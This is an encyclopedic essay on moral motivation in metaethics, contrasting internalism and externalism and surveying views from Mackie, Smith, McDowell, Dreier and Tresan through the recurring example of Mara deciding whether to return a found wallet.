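# Moral judgement and motivation: internalism, externalism, and whether an agent can know moral facts without being moved by them

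## Moral judgement, motivation and the question of keeping them apart

In moral philosophy, the study of moral motivation deals with the link between what people think they ought to do and what they are inclined to do. People who conclude that an act is right usually feel some pull towards it, and when they change their minds, the pull usually shifts too. Some philosophers think nobody can hold a moral view without feeling this pull, while others think the pull depends on a further desire that a person might lack. The disagreement affects whether an agent could know what morality requires of her and still act only on her own interests.

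Suppose Mara finds a wallet with 400 in cash and the owner's address inside. Nobody saw her pick it up, and returning it would bring her no reward or other benefit. She judges that she morally ought to return it, even though she would be better off keeping it.

If moral realists are correct that some moral judgements are true of the world, then keeping the wallet has the moral property of wrongness and returning it has the moral property of rightness. The acts have these properties because of ordinary features, such as that the money belongs to somebody else and that the owner will be short of it. These are called right-making features, even when they make an act wrong. Mara's moral judgement is the mental state of holding that she ought to return the wallet. She could be in that state without saying so, and she could be mistaken. Her motivation is whatever inclines her to keep the wallet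 or return it, including any inclination she doesn't act on. The fact that the 400 would clear a debt is a prudential consideration, which means it concerns what is good for Mara herself over her life as a whole.

In *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, Faraci and McPherson (2017) confine the question to judgements an agent makes about herself, of the form "I ought to do this". The restriction matters because a more general judgement may not motivate someone who doesn't realise it applies to her. If Mara judges that whoever picked up the wallet ought to return it, but she mistook it for her own and doesn't know that she is the finder, nobody would expect her to feel moved to return it.

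Motivational internalism (internalism) is the thesis that moral judgement necessarily comes with some motivation to act on it, perhaps under stated conditions. Motivational externalism (externalism) is the view that internalism is false and that moral judgement motivates people only contingently. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) gives the version without conditions, simple internalism, which says it is impossible to judge that one morally ought to do something without having at least some motivation to do it. A single possible counterexample would refute this claim, which is why so much of the literature discusses the amoralist, someone who sincerely makes such a judgement but has no motivation to act on it. Other internalists add conditions, or accept that a person can make a moral judgement without being motivated by it if there is motivation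 elsewhere in her life or community.

Neither thesis settles what Mara will do. "At least some" motivation may be too weak to outweigh her desire for the money, so simple internalism is compatible with weakness of will, as Faraci and McPherson point out. They contrast it with Allan Gibbard's much stronger thesis that anyone who judges that she ought to act, and is of one mind about it, will at least try. On J. L. Mackie's reading, Plato went further still and held that whoever knows the Good will pursue it against any contrary inclination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that a grasp of morality's demands must overpower other motives. An internalist can therefore expect Mara to keep the wallet, but a simple internalist cannot accept that she judges as she does and has no inclination at all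 to give it back.

One argument that the link between moral judgement and motivation is necessary, and not just common, uses an example from Michael Smith, retold by Faraci and McPherson. Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994) set the terms for much of the later debate. In the example, Smith is waiting for a charity collector to knock and wonders whether he ought to give, and a friend persuades him that he ought. If he then gives nothing, we look for a special explanation, such as a second change of mind or weakness of will. If the friend had persuaded him only that giving was good etiquette, there would be nothing to explain. This contrast is real, but it is evidence about what we expect of people who make moral judgements, and it does not show that a moral judgement without motivation is impossible.

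### Theses with similar names

Philosophers use "internalism" for several easily confused claims, only one of which is about how moral judgement affects the person who makes it.

| Thesis | What it connects | Applied to Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Motivational internalism | A moral judgement and motivation | If she judges that she ought to return the wallet, she has some motivation to return it |
| Existence internalism | A moral status and the power to motivate | Returning the wallet cannot be right unless a grasp of its rightness could move someone |
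| Reasons internalism | A reason and the agent's motives | She has a reason to return it only if that reason connects with motives she has or could come to have |
| Moral rationalism | An obligation and a reason | If she is obliged to return it, there is a reason for her to return it |

Two small changes to the case separate motivational from existence internalism. Suppose the owner had left the wallet for Mara as a present. She has no obligation to return it, but she does not know this and still judges that she has. Motivational internalism applies to her, since it concerns her judgement whether or not it is true, but existence internalism does not, because returning the wallet is not in fact obligatory. Now suppose instead that the wallet was not a present and she drops it into her bag without a thought. She is obliged to return it but has not judged that she is, so only existence internalism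 applies.

Reasons internalism concerns normative reasons, the considerations that count for or against an act, rather than whatever explains it. Its best-known defender, Bernard Williams, held that a consideration can be a reason for someone only if it can connect with her existing motives, perhaps after sound deliberation. On this view, a sufficiently selfish Mara might have no reason to return the wallet. Moral rationalism, by contrast, holds that if she is obliged to return it, she has a reason to. Together, the two views imply that an obligation requires a possible motive in the agent, which is a form of existence internalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) traces much of modern ethics to the resulting difficulty that, if reasons depend on actual desires and wrongness entails reasons, what is wrong for Mara depends on what she happens to want. Philippa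 Foot avoided this difficulty by giving up moral rationalism and allowing that an act can be wrong for someone who has no reason to avoid it.

None of this implies motivational internalism. The link between obligation and reasons may hold even if Mara is unaware of it, and she may judge that returning the wallet is right without asking whether she has a reason to do it. The labels are also confusing, because Björklund and colleagues treat "existence internalism" as another name for reasons internalism, while some philosophers use "reasons internalism" for what the table lists as moral rationalism.

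"Ought" is also ambiguous. Faraci and McPherson separate the moral ought from the ought that purports to settle what to do, which they call ethical. Someone who rejects moral rationalism could hold that she morally ought to return the wallet but that, everything considered, she ought to keep it. It is harder to imagine someone indifferent to her own overall verdict about what to do than someone indifferent to morality. An agent guided by prudence might then have a firm internal link between her overall verdicts and her motives, but none between her moral judgements and her motives.

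### Belief, desire and direction of fit

The dispute matters beyond moral psychology because of the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that belief alone never motivates and that a desire is always needed as well. (Scholars disagree about whether David Hume himself held it.) On this theory, Mara's belief that the owner lives in the next street won't move her to go there unless she also wants the owner to have the money back, or wants something else that she could achieve by going.

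The usual defence appeals to direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a detective following a shopper round a grocery store, each holding a list. If the shopper's list includes butter but the cart has none, the shopper corrects the cart, whereas the detective would correct her list. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they are supposed to fit the world, and contrary evidence counts against them. Desires are like the shopper's list, so Mara's wish to be out of debt is not defective just because she is in debt. If no single state can have both directions of fit, a belief about what is right cannot itself be what moves her.

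Anti-Humeans deny this. Some hold that Mara's belief that she ought to return the wallet can move her directly. Others hold that the belief produces a desire, and that the belief and desire then move her together. Margaret Little answers the argument from direction of fit by arguing that a single state can, without contradiction, be belief-like towards one proposition (that the wallet ought to be returned) and desire-like towards another (that the wallet is returned).

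Humeans also argue that motivation varies among people who share a moral belief. Two people may both believe that giving to famine relief is a duty, but only one of them gives. Russ Shafer-Landau replies that the two may differ in other beliefs, or that the one who doesn't give may have a competing motive that hides the one her belief produced. He also describes a woman who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer, enrols in law school, and discovers that she never wanted to be one. He suggests that her mistaken belief about her desire explains her enrolment better than a desire would. A Humean can reply that the woman may have wanted to please her parents, or wanted the prestige, or wanted to study law until she found out what it was like.

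The argument tends to stall at this point because Humeans can nearly always propose an unnoticed desire, anti-Humeans an unnoticed difference in belief, and introspection is too unreliable to show which is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Humeanism is probably still the dominant view, but it leaves open whether the question is conceptual, empirical or part of some larger theory of agency.

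### Three claims in conflict

Three attractive claims conflict: moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false (cognitivism); moral judgements necessarily motivate (internalism); and beliefs alone do not motivate (the Humean theory). In *The Refined Moral Problem*, Smith (2023) sorts the main positions by the claim each one rejects. Non-cognitivists such as A. J. Ayer deny that moral judgements are beliefs. On their view, when Mara judges that she ought to return the wallet, she is in a desire-like state, which explains why she feels a pull to return it. Externalists such as Foot accept that moral judgements are beliefs but deny that they necessarily motivate. Anti-Humeans such as John McDowell accept both cognitivism and internalism but hold that beliefs alone can motivate.

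The three claims are inconsistent if Mara's judgement is only a belief, if that belief guarantees motivation whatever else is going on in her mind, and if no belief can guarantee a desire. Looser readings remove the contradiction. Smith's version, in his contribution to Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), refers only to "some sort of a necessary connection" between judgement and motive, and his solution relies on that looser wording. On his account, to judge an act right is to believe, roughly, that all of us would want it done if we were fully rational. Rationality requires Mara's desires to match that belief, so she is irrational if they do not. If they do, she is moved by a desire separate from the belief, as the Humean theory requires. All three claims can then be true, but the internalism holds only for rational agents. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*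 (2024), Smith still regards the apparent conflict as the central organising problem of metaethics, although he now thinks that the way his earlier book reached its theory of value was a dead end.

The non-cognitivist may also need a weaker premise than internalism. Eggers (2015) argues in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism* that if beliefs cannot motivate by themselves, it is enough that every moral judgement can, even if it does not always do so. If Mara made a moral judgement and felt nothing, she would then refute simple internalism but not the argument against cognitivism. Eggers adds that non-cognitivists usually put forward a conceptual thesis about what moral judgement is. They cannot validly derive it from a premise about how human beliefs happen to work, so the Humean premise has to be conceptual too.

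A more basic doubt is whether the link between moral judgement and motivation shows what kind of attitude a moral judgement is. Philosophers have generally assumed that if internalism is true, moral judgements must consist of attitudes that nobody can have without being motivated, and that if externalism is true, they must consist of attitudes that people can have without being motivated. Jon Tresan challenged the internalist half of this assumption with an analogy that Björklund and colleagues report. Necessarily, every planet orbits a star, but nothing in the body itself forces it to; we do not count it as a planet unless it does. In the same way, a state might count as a moral judgement only when motivation accompanies it, and still be an ordinary belief that does not itself motivate.

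Ragnar Francén made the parallel case about externalism in *Reconsidering the Meta-ethical Implications of Motivational Internalism and Externalism* (2020). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he argues that externalism is consistent with moral judgements being attitudes that one cannot have without being motivated. The wallet example shows how both could be true. Finding something does not necessarily mean finding money, but what Mara found was money, and nobody can find that without finding money. Likewise, the concept of moral judgement might not require motivation, even though the states that fit the concept in human beings are motivating ones. If Tresan and Francén are right, a verdict for internalism or externalism does not by itself settle whether Mara's judgement is a belief or a desire, though it would still matter for the practical question of whether she can make the judgement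 and remain unmoved.

### Four ways to keep moral properties out

Suppose somebody tells Mara to decide about the wallet on prudential grounds alone and keep moral properties out of it. The instruction could mean four things. It could concern her awareness, so that she forms no view about whether keeping the wallet is wrong. It could concern her deliberation, so that she may have such a view but does not weigh it. It could concern her motivation, so that neither the wrongness nor her judgement about it contributes to what inclines her. Or it could concern her action, so that she does what she would have done whatever the moral properties of her options.

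Mara can meet some of these requirements and fail others. She may be clear that keeping the wallet is wrong, yet consider only her debts and the chance that somebody saw her when deciding what to do. She is then aware of moral properties but does not deliberate about them. They may still influence her motivation. Smith distinguishes the desire that causes an act, which can stay in the background, from the consideration the agent attends to while deliberating. A background reluctance to do wrong might lead Mara to take a remote risk of discovery more seriously than she otherwise would, even though she weighs only prudential considerations.

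The opposite is also conceivable. Mara reasons that keeping the wallet is wrong, that people resent wrongdoing, and that she would lose friends if the story got out. The wrongness is part of her reasoning, but only the wish to keep her friends moves her. An externalist can accept this description, but a simple internalist must add that if she sincerely judges that she ought to return the wallet, she has some motivation to do so, however little she notices it.

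Motivation is easier to separate from action. If Mara feels the pull of duty but keeps the 400 exactly as she would have done without that pull, moral properties have affected her motivation but not her action. The reverse case, in which they affect her action without any moral motivation, is less obvious. Imagine that Mara never thinks in moral terms but knows that poor owners search harder for a lost wallet than rich ones, so she returns a poor man's wallet and keeps a rich man's. The owner's poverty makes the theft both a worse wrong and a greater risk. A feature that underlies the moral properties of her act therefore guides what she does, although she has no moral thought or motive.

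Doing what one judges right also does not show that the judgement motivated the act. Björklund and colleagues describe cases from Andrew Sneddon in which people are motivated to act as they judge they morally should, but only by non-moral considerations. If the wallet's owner offered a reward, Mara might judge that she ought to return the wallet but do so purely for the reward. Sneddon sees nothing insincere or irrational in such a person and treats her as a counterexample to simple internalism. But simple internalism, taken literally, requires only that she have some motivation to return the wallet, and the reward provides it. The objection therefore succeeds only against internalists who mean that the motivation must come from the judgement. Testing the literal thesis requires removing the reward and every other advantage of honesty, then asking whether Mara could still judge that she ought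 to return the wallet while having no motivation at all to do so.

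## The versions of internalism and what each one claims

Simple internalists claim that a person cannot judge lying to be wrong without being at all motivated to avoid it, whatever state she is in. Most later internalists accept that she can in some circumstances, for instance if she is severely depressed, or if she used to care about honesty and no longer does. All of them place the link with motivation in her judgement. An older and stronger view places it in the moral property itself, so that anyone who becomes aware that an act is wrong will recoil from it.

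### Properties that move whoever knows them

Mackie thought that several great philosophers, including Kant and Sidgwick, had pictured moral properties in this way, but he described the picture most clearly when writing about Plato. In Plato's theory, the Form of the Good is eternal and exists outside anyone's mind, and good things are good because they participate in it. The philosopher-kings of the *Republic* come to know the Form through their education. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mackie took Plato to believe that a city could trust such rulers with unchecked power, because their knowledge alone would impel them to pursue the good.

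On this reading, knowledge of the Good motivates a person independently of any desire she already has, and the resulting motive overrides all others. If returning the wallet had a property like this and Mara knew it, she would return it no matter how badly she needed the money, even if she had never cared about honesty or the owner.

This is an extreme form of existence internalism, since nothing could be good unless knowledge of it had this effect. Williams would conclude that a thoroughly selfish Mara has no reason to return the wallet, while Plato, as Mackie reads him, would conclude that she does not yet know the Good.

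Mackie himself denied that anything has such a property. *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), a set of Harvard lecture notes, compares his argument with the case against phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed in. Phlogiston would have to be stored in every flammable body and released when it burns. Nothing fits that description, so phlogiston does not exist. Likewise, Mackie argued, moral values would have to be objectively prescriptive, with a demand for action built into them, and nothing in the world is like that. He denied that such values exist because they would be utterly different from everything else we know of, and because we would need a special faculty, different from our ordinary ways of knowing, to detect them.

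Mackie called this strangeness "queerness." His conclusion is an error theory, on which ordinary moral talk contains a false assumption, much as talk of unicorns does. The theory does not imply that Mara may keep the wallet, because moral permissibility would also be a property that nothing has. This is the standard interpretation of Mackie, and it relies on the premise that moral values would have to be objective to exist. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes that Mackie was this kind of nihilist.

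The strangeness may not come from motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* points out that Mackie used a second illustration, from the eighteenth-century philosopher Samuel Clarke, who believed in necessary relations of fitness between situations and actions. Plato's Form motivates anyone who recognises it, whereas Clarke's situations only require an action, and people can ignore a requirement. Mara could recognise that her situation requires her to return the wallet and feel nothing, just as a conscript can understand an order without any inclination to obey it. Only a property of Plato's kind would make it impossible to know a moral fact and remain unmoved.

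Another strand of the argument does depend on motivation. As *The Argument from Queerness* reconstructs it, objective values would have to exist independently of our attitudes, yet knowing them would have to motivate us intrinsically, and nothing could meet both conditions. A realist can avoid this conclusion by denying that moral knowledge motivates intrinsically. Jonas Olson, an error theorist, in effect concedes this. Morton and Sampson (2014), in *Parsimony and the Argument from Queerness*, report that he set the motivational argument aside because it relies on an implausibly strong internalism that few of its targets accept.

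Olson found it strange that a fact could count in favour of an act whatever anyone wants and whatever rules anyone has adopted. A chess player's reason not to move her rook diagonally disappears if she stops caring about the game, but moral reasons supposedly remain whatever she cares about. Morton and Sampson reply that being fundamentally unlike everything else is no evidence against a thing's existence. If it were, we would have to give up physical objects, because adding one to a world without any would also add a fundamentally new type of thing. Either way, Olson's version of the argument threatens the existence of Mara's obligation, not her ability to recognise it with indifference.

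Realists can therefore agree with Mackie that nothing has the power to motivate that Plato attributed to the Good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no realist needs to think that awareness of a moral fact would motivate every person regardless of her circumstances and psychological make-up. Mara might grasp that keeping the wallet is wrong but not be moved, because she is temporarily irrational or because of a permanent feature of her character. Even a realist who thinks that awareness of moral facts would motivate every rational and unimpaired person can deny that this motivation would be decisive.

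Christine Korsgaard agrees with Mackie about Plato's values, but she still thinks that people and other animals can place demands on us and get us to act on them. The Encyclopedia notes that most philosophers, including many who sympathise with her broadly Kantian approach, find this idea elusive.

### Why the judgement matters more than the property

Mistaken judgements motivate people as well as true ones do, which is hard to explain if the moral property itself is what motivates people. Suppose again that the owner left the wallet as a present for Mara, but she doesn't know this. She judges that she ought to return it, and she is as motivated to do so as she would be if she were right. But returning it is not obligatory here, so its being obligatory cannot be what motivates her. She makes the same judgement in both cases, so that judgement could explain her motivation in both.

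Changes of mind also suggest that Mara's motivation follows her opinion about the act, not the act's actual moral properties. Suppose the wallet is not a present, but a friend wrongly persuades her that it is. Her motivation fades, although her obligation is unchanged. If she then discovers the friend's mistake, her motivation returns.

A defender of Mackie's Plato could reply that the property moves people who know it, while a convincing imitation moves people who are mistaken. This reply is consistent, but it needs two explanations for what looks like one phenomenon, and the imitation would have to affect people just as the property does. Philosophers have mostly preferred to explain moral motivation through moral judgement.

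If moral judgement is necessarily linked to motivation, then so is moral knowledge, because if Mara knows that she ought to return the wallet, she also judges that she ought to. Plato links motivation only to knowledge, so on his view Mara could correctly believe that she ought to return the wallet, without knowing it, and be indifferent.

### Simple internalism, exactly stated

According to simple internalism, anyone who judges that she morally ought to act always has at least some motivation to do so, even if she is depressed, and regardless of her upbringing or the habits of her community. The strength of her motivation need not match her confidence in the judgement. Nick Zangwill has attacked the further claim that it must, using cases in which motivation dwindles without disappearing.

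Small changes of wording alter the thesis. *Weak Motivational Internalism, Lite* offers three formulations of the internalist's central claim:

- If someone judges an act right for her to perform, she has at least some motivation to perform it.
- Her sincere judgement that she ought to act provides her with some motivation.
- If she makes a moral judgement, she has some desire that favours whatever course of action the judgement entails.

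Only the second version conflicts with the case of someone who returns the wallet purely for a reward, because only that version makes the judgement the source of the motivation. The third allows for a motive that existed before the judgement, such as a standing desire to do whatever is right. An externalist could agree that many people have such a desire but deny that everyone who makes moral judgements must have it.

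Simple internalism has proved hard to defend because people seem able to make moral judgements while too apathetic, depressed or exhausted to have any motivation to act on them. Internalists who accept such cases have usually added a condition to their claim.

### Conditional internalism and the charge of triviality

Björklund and colleagues give the conditional thesis a general form: necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, then she has at least some motivation to do it if she is *C*. The content of the thesis depends on which condition replaces *C*.

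A careless choice of *C* makes the thesis trivial. If *C* means "such that her moral judgements motivate her", nobody could deny the thesis, but a similar formula could link any two states. For example, anyone who believes that it is raining wants to dance, provided she is the sort of person in whom that belief produces that desire. The problem is less obvious if *C* means "morally good". Externalists can accept this version too, because responding to one's moral judgements is plausibly part of being a good person. They would say that the thesis is then only about goodness, not judgement.

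Björklund and colleagues attribute the charge of vacuity to several critics, including James Lenman and Adina Roskies. They add Caj Strandberg's worry that a badly chosen condition would leave internalism unable to explain anything. To avoid both problems, internalists need a condition that we can apply to Mara without first knowing whether morality moves her. They also need to explain why people who meet the condition would be motivated to act on their moral judgements.

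#### Psychologically normal

One proposal is that the link holds for anyone who is psychologically normal. Björklund and colleagues associate it with Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, among others. The idea suits non-cognitivists, who can treat a moral judgement as a desire-like disposition to act. A sugar cube is soluble even if it stays dry and never dissolves. Similarly, Mara's judgement might dispose her to return the wallet even while depression prevents her from being motivated to do so. Her lack of motivation would then be no evidence that her judgement was a belief.

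A related proposal appeals to function. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood because of how hearts came to exist. If moral judgements exist because they led people to act, a judgement that fails to motivate may still be a moral judgement, though a defective one.

"Normal" is hard to define here. If it means "usual", the link is not necessary, because indifference would be normal if most people were indifferent. If it means "free of mental disorder", and doctors can diagnose the disorders without asking about moral motivation, the thesis is not trivial, but it is open to counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that motivation seems to fail in people who are fully sound and self-possessed, as well as in those who are dejected or confused. Internalists could classify the sound and self-possessed people as abnormal too, but if the only reason for doing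 so is that morality does not move them, the thesis becomes trivial.

The appeal to function is stronger, since we could investigate the history of moral judgement independently. But it would establish only that moral judgement as a general practice is linked to action, not that a particular healthy person who judges that she ought to return a wallet must feel inclined to do so.

#### Practically rational

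Smith and Korsgaard hold that moral judgement necessarily motivates an agent if she is practically rational. *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation* quotes what Smith called the practicality requirement in *The Moral Problem*: necessarily, if an agent judges that it is right for her to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, then either she has some motivation to act in that way in those circumstances or she is practically irrational.

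Smith derived the requirement from an analysis of rightness. On this analysis, an act is right for someone if she would want herself to do it if she were fully rational, and if that desire has the kind of content that distinguishes morality, such as a concern for people's flourishing or for treating them with equal respect. A fully rational agent is neither ignorant nor mistaken about how to achieve her ends, and her desires are suitably general and form a coherent and unified set. Smith added that the desires of all fully rational agents would converge. Without that addition, what is right for Mara could depend on whatever she happened to want to begin with.

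Smith's analysis concerns what a fully rational Mara would want the actual Mara to do, given the actual Mara's weaknesses, so the rational Mara is an adviser rather than a model to copy. Smith gives the example of a person who wants only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Eating an apple would bring her more pleasure in the long run than eating a chocolate, and her rational counterpart, who finds the choice easy, would eat the apple. But if the actual person could resist the chocolate only through a painful effort of self-control, and the pain would outweigh the benefit, her counterpart would advise her to eat the chocolate.

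The practicality requirement follows from this analysis. If Mara judges that returning the wallet is right, she believes that she would want herself to return it if she were fully rational. If she has no desire to return it, her desires conflict with that belief, so she is incoherent by her own standards. The argument doesn't require showing that her original desires were bad or that selfishness as such is irrational.

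Smith calls the requirement wide-scope because it prohibits a combination of states without specifying which one to change. Mara could become coherent by acquiring a desire to return the wallet or by giving up the judgement that she ought to. As with simple internalism, the desire can satisfy the requirement even if she resists it.

The charge of triviality has less force here, because the same kind of coherence matters outside morality. Suppose Mara believes that she would want to see a dentist if she were thinking clearly, but has no desire at all to see one. She seems irrational in the same way, and we can say so without mentioning moral motivation. Smith has thus given both an independent description of the condition and an explanation of why it links judgement with motivation. (He also argued that externalists make good people into fetishists about rightness, but the practicality requirement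 does not need that argument.)

Smith's explanation depends on his analysis of rightness. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, denies that our reasons for action match the desires we would have if we were fully rational, and he finds Smith's defence of the practicality requirement unsuccessful. The difficulty is clearest for someone who rejects moral rationalism. Like Foot, she might judge that returning the wallet is morally required but doubt that she has any reason to return it. If her judgement involves no belief about what she would want if fully rational, her lack of desire to return it doesn't conflict with any of her beliefs. Smith has to say either that she does not really think returning the wallet is right, or that she is committed to a belief about reasons that she sincerely denies holding.

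*Moral Requirements Are Still Not Rational Requirements* raises a different problem. Smith argued that because it is irrational not to be moved by one's moral judgements, reason requires everyone to find out what is right and be moved to do it. The paper objects that this does not follow, because moral judgements can be mistaken. When the wallet is a present, coherence requires the misinformed Mara to feel some pull towards returning it, but morality does not. The practicality requirement therefore supports only a demand for coherence with one's own moral opinions, not a demand for responsiveness to the moral truth.

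### What Smith withdrew and what he kept

The analysis of rightness in *The Moral Problem* describes what people believe when they believe an act is right. As Smith and colleagues noted in 1989, a theory of this kind is compatible with an error theory on which all such beliefs are false. If fully rational agents would not converge on the same desires, nothing has the property that people attribute to acts when they call them right. Smith therefore also needed an argument that such agents would converge.

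In his 1994 book, Smith argued that as people improved their moral reasoning and tested their principles against one another's, their beliefs about what is desirable would converge, and their desires would follow. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* he accepts that this argument fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, a utilitarian and a contractualist, who carefully consider each other's premises and reject them. To say which of them is the ideal reasoner, we would need to know which premises deserve to be believed. We cannot choose the premises that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because the convergence of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish that truth. In the book, Smith had said that people who reason badly are guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now concedes that he could not define these faults without presupposing the answer.

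He has also changed his aims. In 1994 he analysed ordinary people's moral concepts, and he thought that philosophers who offered different analyses misunderstood their own concepts. He now accepts that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he imagined. He claims that moral concepts of the kind he describes are available to anyone who understands the basic structure of the world, including the fact that it contains agents.

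Smith still believes in a necessary connection of some sort between moral judgement and motivation, and he still accepts Hume's view of what motivation consists in. He also keeps moral rationalism and the idea that we should understand value through the desires of an idealised agent. But he needed a new reason to think that all ideal agents would share certain desires.

Smith finds a standard for agents in the nature of agency. Some kinds of thing, which Judith Jarvis Thomson called goodness-fixing kinds, come with their own standard of success. A parasite, for example, is good of its kind if it is good at getting nourishment from its host. Agents have beliefs about means and desires for ends, and for agents capable of having reasons, Smith takes the standard to be how robustly they do what they have reason to do. An agent who succeeds only because conditions happen to be favourable falls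 short of this standard.

Suppose an agent's reasons depended only on her own desires, made coherent and combined with accurate beliefs about how to satisfy them. Even with perfect self-control, her success would be fragile, because acting on her present desires might frustrate her later ones, and other people might get in her way. Smith argues that her success would be more robust if the standard for an ideal agent included a desire that everyone have the capacities to satisfy their desires and learn how to do so, and a desire not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities. An ideal agent has both desires, and lives among other ideal agents who have them too.

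Since every ideal agent has these desires, the reasons they support apply to everyone, whatever they happen to want. Smith now identifies these reasons with moral reasons, and holds that an act is wrong if there is a decisive moral reason against it. All other reasons depend on desires that an ideal agent could lack. Smith no longer requires ideal agents to converge on those desires, because people may choose to live in very different ways. Mara's reason to clear her debt could depend on such a desire, while her reason not to frustrate the owner's plans would be a moral one.

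This puts concern for one's own future and concern for other people under the same standard. Taking 400 that her future self will need for rent and taking 400 from a stranger both interfere with somebody's pursuit of their ends. Smith thinks an agent who did not mind doing either would be open to criticism, even if her desires were perfectly coherent. His opponent, who allows criticism of desires only for incoherence, cannot criticise her for either.

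The new theory still supports a conditional internalism. If Mara believes that she has most reason to return the wallet and does not want to, she has failed to exercise self-control, the capacity an ideal agent uses to bring her desires into line with such beliefs. But Smith can now criticise her even if she makes no moral judgement, because she lacks the desire not to interfere. This makes the charge of triviality harder to dismiss, since an ideal agent who must have moral desires in order to count as ideal will obviously have moral motivation. Smith's defence has to be that he derives these desires from the standard of robust agency rather than writing them into the definition.

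That derivation is incomplete. Smith postpones arguing that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one, and he admits that the contents and weights of the two moral reasons are vague. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) presents the outcome as two moral principles, one resembling deontology and the other consequentialism, which people must weigh against each other and against non-moral considerations. Mara could also accept that she is a fragile agent by Smith's standard and ask why that should trouble her while her own plans are going well. Smith can answer that the standard is internal to agency and applies to her whether she likes it or not. But a standard can apply to someone without giving her a reason to meet it, as the example of the parasite suggests, so Smith needs a further argument.

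### Morally perceptive

McDowell's version of the condition is that the agent must be morally perceptive. Most people can learn to say that Mara ought to return the wallet, but a perceptive person sees the situation as calling for its return, in the light of a wider understanding of how to live. McDowell holds that nobody can see it this way without being motivated, so people who make the same judgement but are not motivated have fundamentally failed to understand something. Björklund and colleagues note that such a perception seems to be both a belief and a desire, which some philosophers call a "besire". The view therefore conflicts with the Humean theory of motivation.

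In *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978), McDowell also claimed that a fully virtuous person's perception of what a situation requires silences competing considerations, whereas we usually imagine an honest person finding that duty outweighs them. A virtuous Mara would know that the 400 would clear her debt, but she would not count this as any reason to keep the wallet. Someone who returns it after struggling with temptation has done the right thing, but her desire for the money has clouded her view of the situation, so she does not see it quite as the virtuous person does.

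Silencing describes some cases well. Few decent people would consider the resale value of a child's wheelchair a reason, however weak, to steal it. It is less convincing when acting rightly means a severe loss. If the 400 would save Mara from eviction, she could return the wallet without hesitation and still think that she had given up something that counted in favour of keeping it. McDowell can accept that she may regret the loss, since he need not deny that losing her home is bad for her. But he must deny that this gave her a reason to act otherwise on this occasion, and it is not clear that she must agree with him to see the situation accurately.

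Whether this version is trivial depends on how we identify perceptive people. A skilled confidence trickster may notice distress sooner than most of us, predict exactly what will hurt, and classify new cases of dishonesty without error. If all this counts as moral perception, the trickster looks like a counterexample. If McDowell's followers reply that he cannot see the wrongness because it does not move him, they make their claim true by definition, and externalists can accept it. To avoid this, they would have to identify something the trickster gets wrong that we could discover without examining his motives.

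Some anti-Humeans, including Jonathan Dancy and Russ Shafer-Landau, do not state a condition under which moral beliefs must motivate. They hold that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves but do not always do so, and that any general description of when they must would be a tautology. Philosophers sometimes place this view between internalism and externalism. It is externalist on the definitions used here because its defenders deny that any informative condition guarantees motivation, even though they accept that moral beliefs need no further desire when they do motivate.

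### Motivation in the past or in the community

Other internalists allow the motivation to accompany connected judgements instead of placing a condition on the judge's present state. Björklund and colleagues call this view deferred internalism. It holds that, necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, then either she has at least some motivation to do it or motivation accompanies some relevantly connected moral judgements. The earlier versions are all direct, because they require the motivation to be present whenever a suitable person makes the judgement.

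The connected judgements may be the person's own. Suppose Mara returned lost property for years because she thought it right, but has since stopped caring about anybody but herself. When she says that she ought to return this wallet, we naturally think she has kept her old opinion and lost only her motivation. We might hesitate to say the same if she had never cared about other people. Blackburn's example of someone who once cared is Milton's Satan, who knew and loved the good before he turned against it.

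On communal versions, the moral judgements connected to motivation are other people's. Jamie Dreier accepts a connection in either the individual or her community, so a person who has never felt any moral motivation can still make moral judgements if she takes part in a practice in which such judgements often motivate people. Tresan may hold a stronger view, on which an individual's motivation is not enough unless her community is motivated too. These philosophers rely on the thought that if a whole population sorted acts into "right" and "wrong" much as we do, but had never felt any inclination to act accordingly, its members would not be making moral judgements.

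Dreier explains the dependence on other people through the meaning of moral words. In a simple form of his theory, "good" refers, roughly, to a property that the speaker likes actions to have. If the speaker is indifferent, her own earlier motives, or those of the people who share the practice with her, can determine which property the word refers to. Her judgement is then an ordinary belief about that property, and she can hold this belief without currently liking the property. It is less clear how Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, can accept deferred internalism. If Mara's present judgement consists of a desire-like state, it is puzzling that she can still make it after the desire has gone.

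Deferred internalism rules out a moral judge whose judgements have no connection with anyone's motivation, past or present, so it is not trivial. Its weakness is the vagueness of "relevantly connected". If a single motivated ancestor were enough, the thesis would exclude almost nobody. Its defenders need to say how close the connection must be and why it matters, as Dreier tries to do with his account of reference. The thesis is still much more permissive than simple internalism, since it allows that a wholly selfish Mara who grew up among honest people could know exactly what morality requires of her and have no inclination to do it.

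### Why the link is necessary

Tresan's non-constitutional internalism explains why the link between moral judgement and motivation is necessary, and it can take any of the forms above. A planet must orbit a star only because we would not otherwise call it a planet, and on Tresan's view a belief must come with motivation only because we would not otherwise call it a moral judgement. Cognitivists can then adopt any theory of what moral beliefs are about. Tresan's own version applies to communities, so beliefs with a certain content count as moral only if beliefs with that content come with motivation in the community.

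Elizabeth Radcliffe attributes a similar view to Hume. On her interpretation, a moral judgement is a belief, but it counts as moral only if a sentiment such as disapproval helped cause it. The sentiment guarantees the connection with motivation, even if the belief alone does not motivate.

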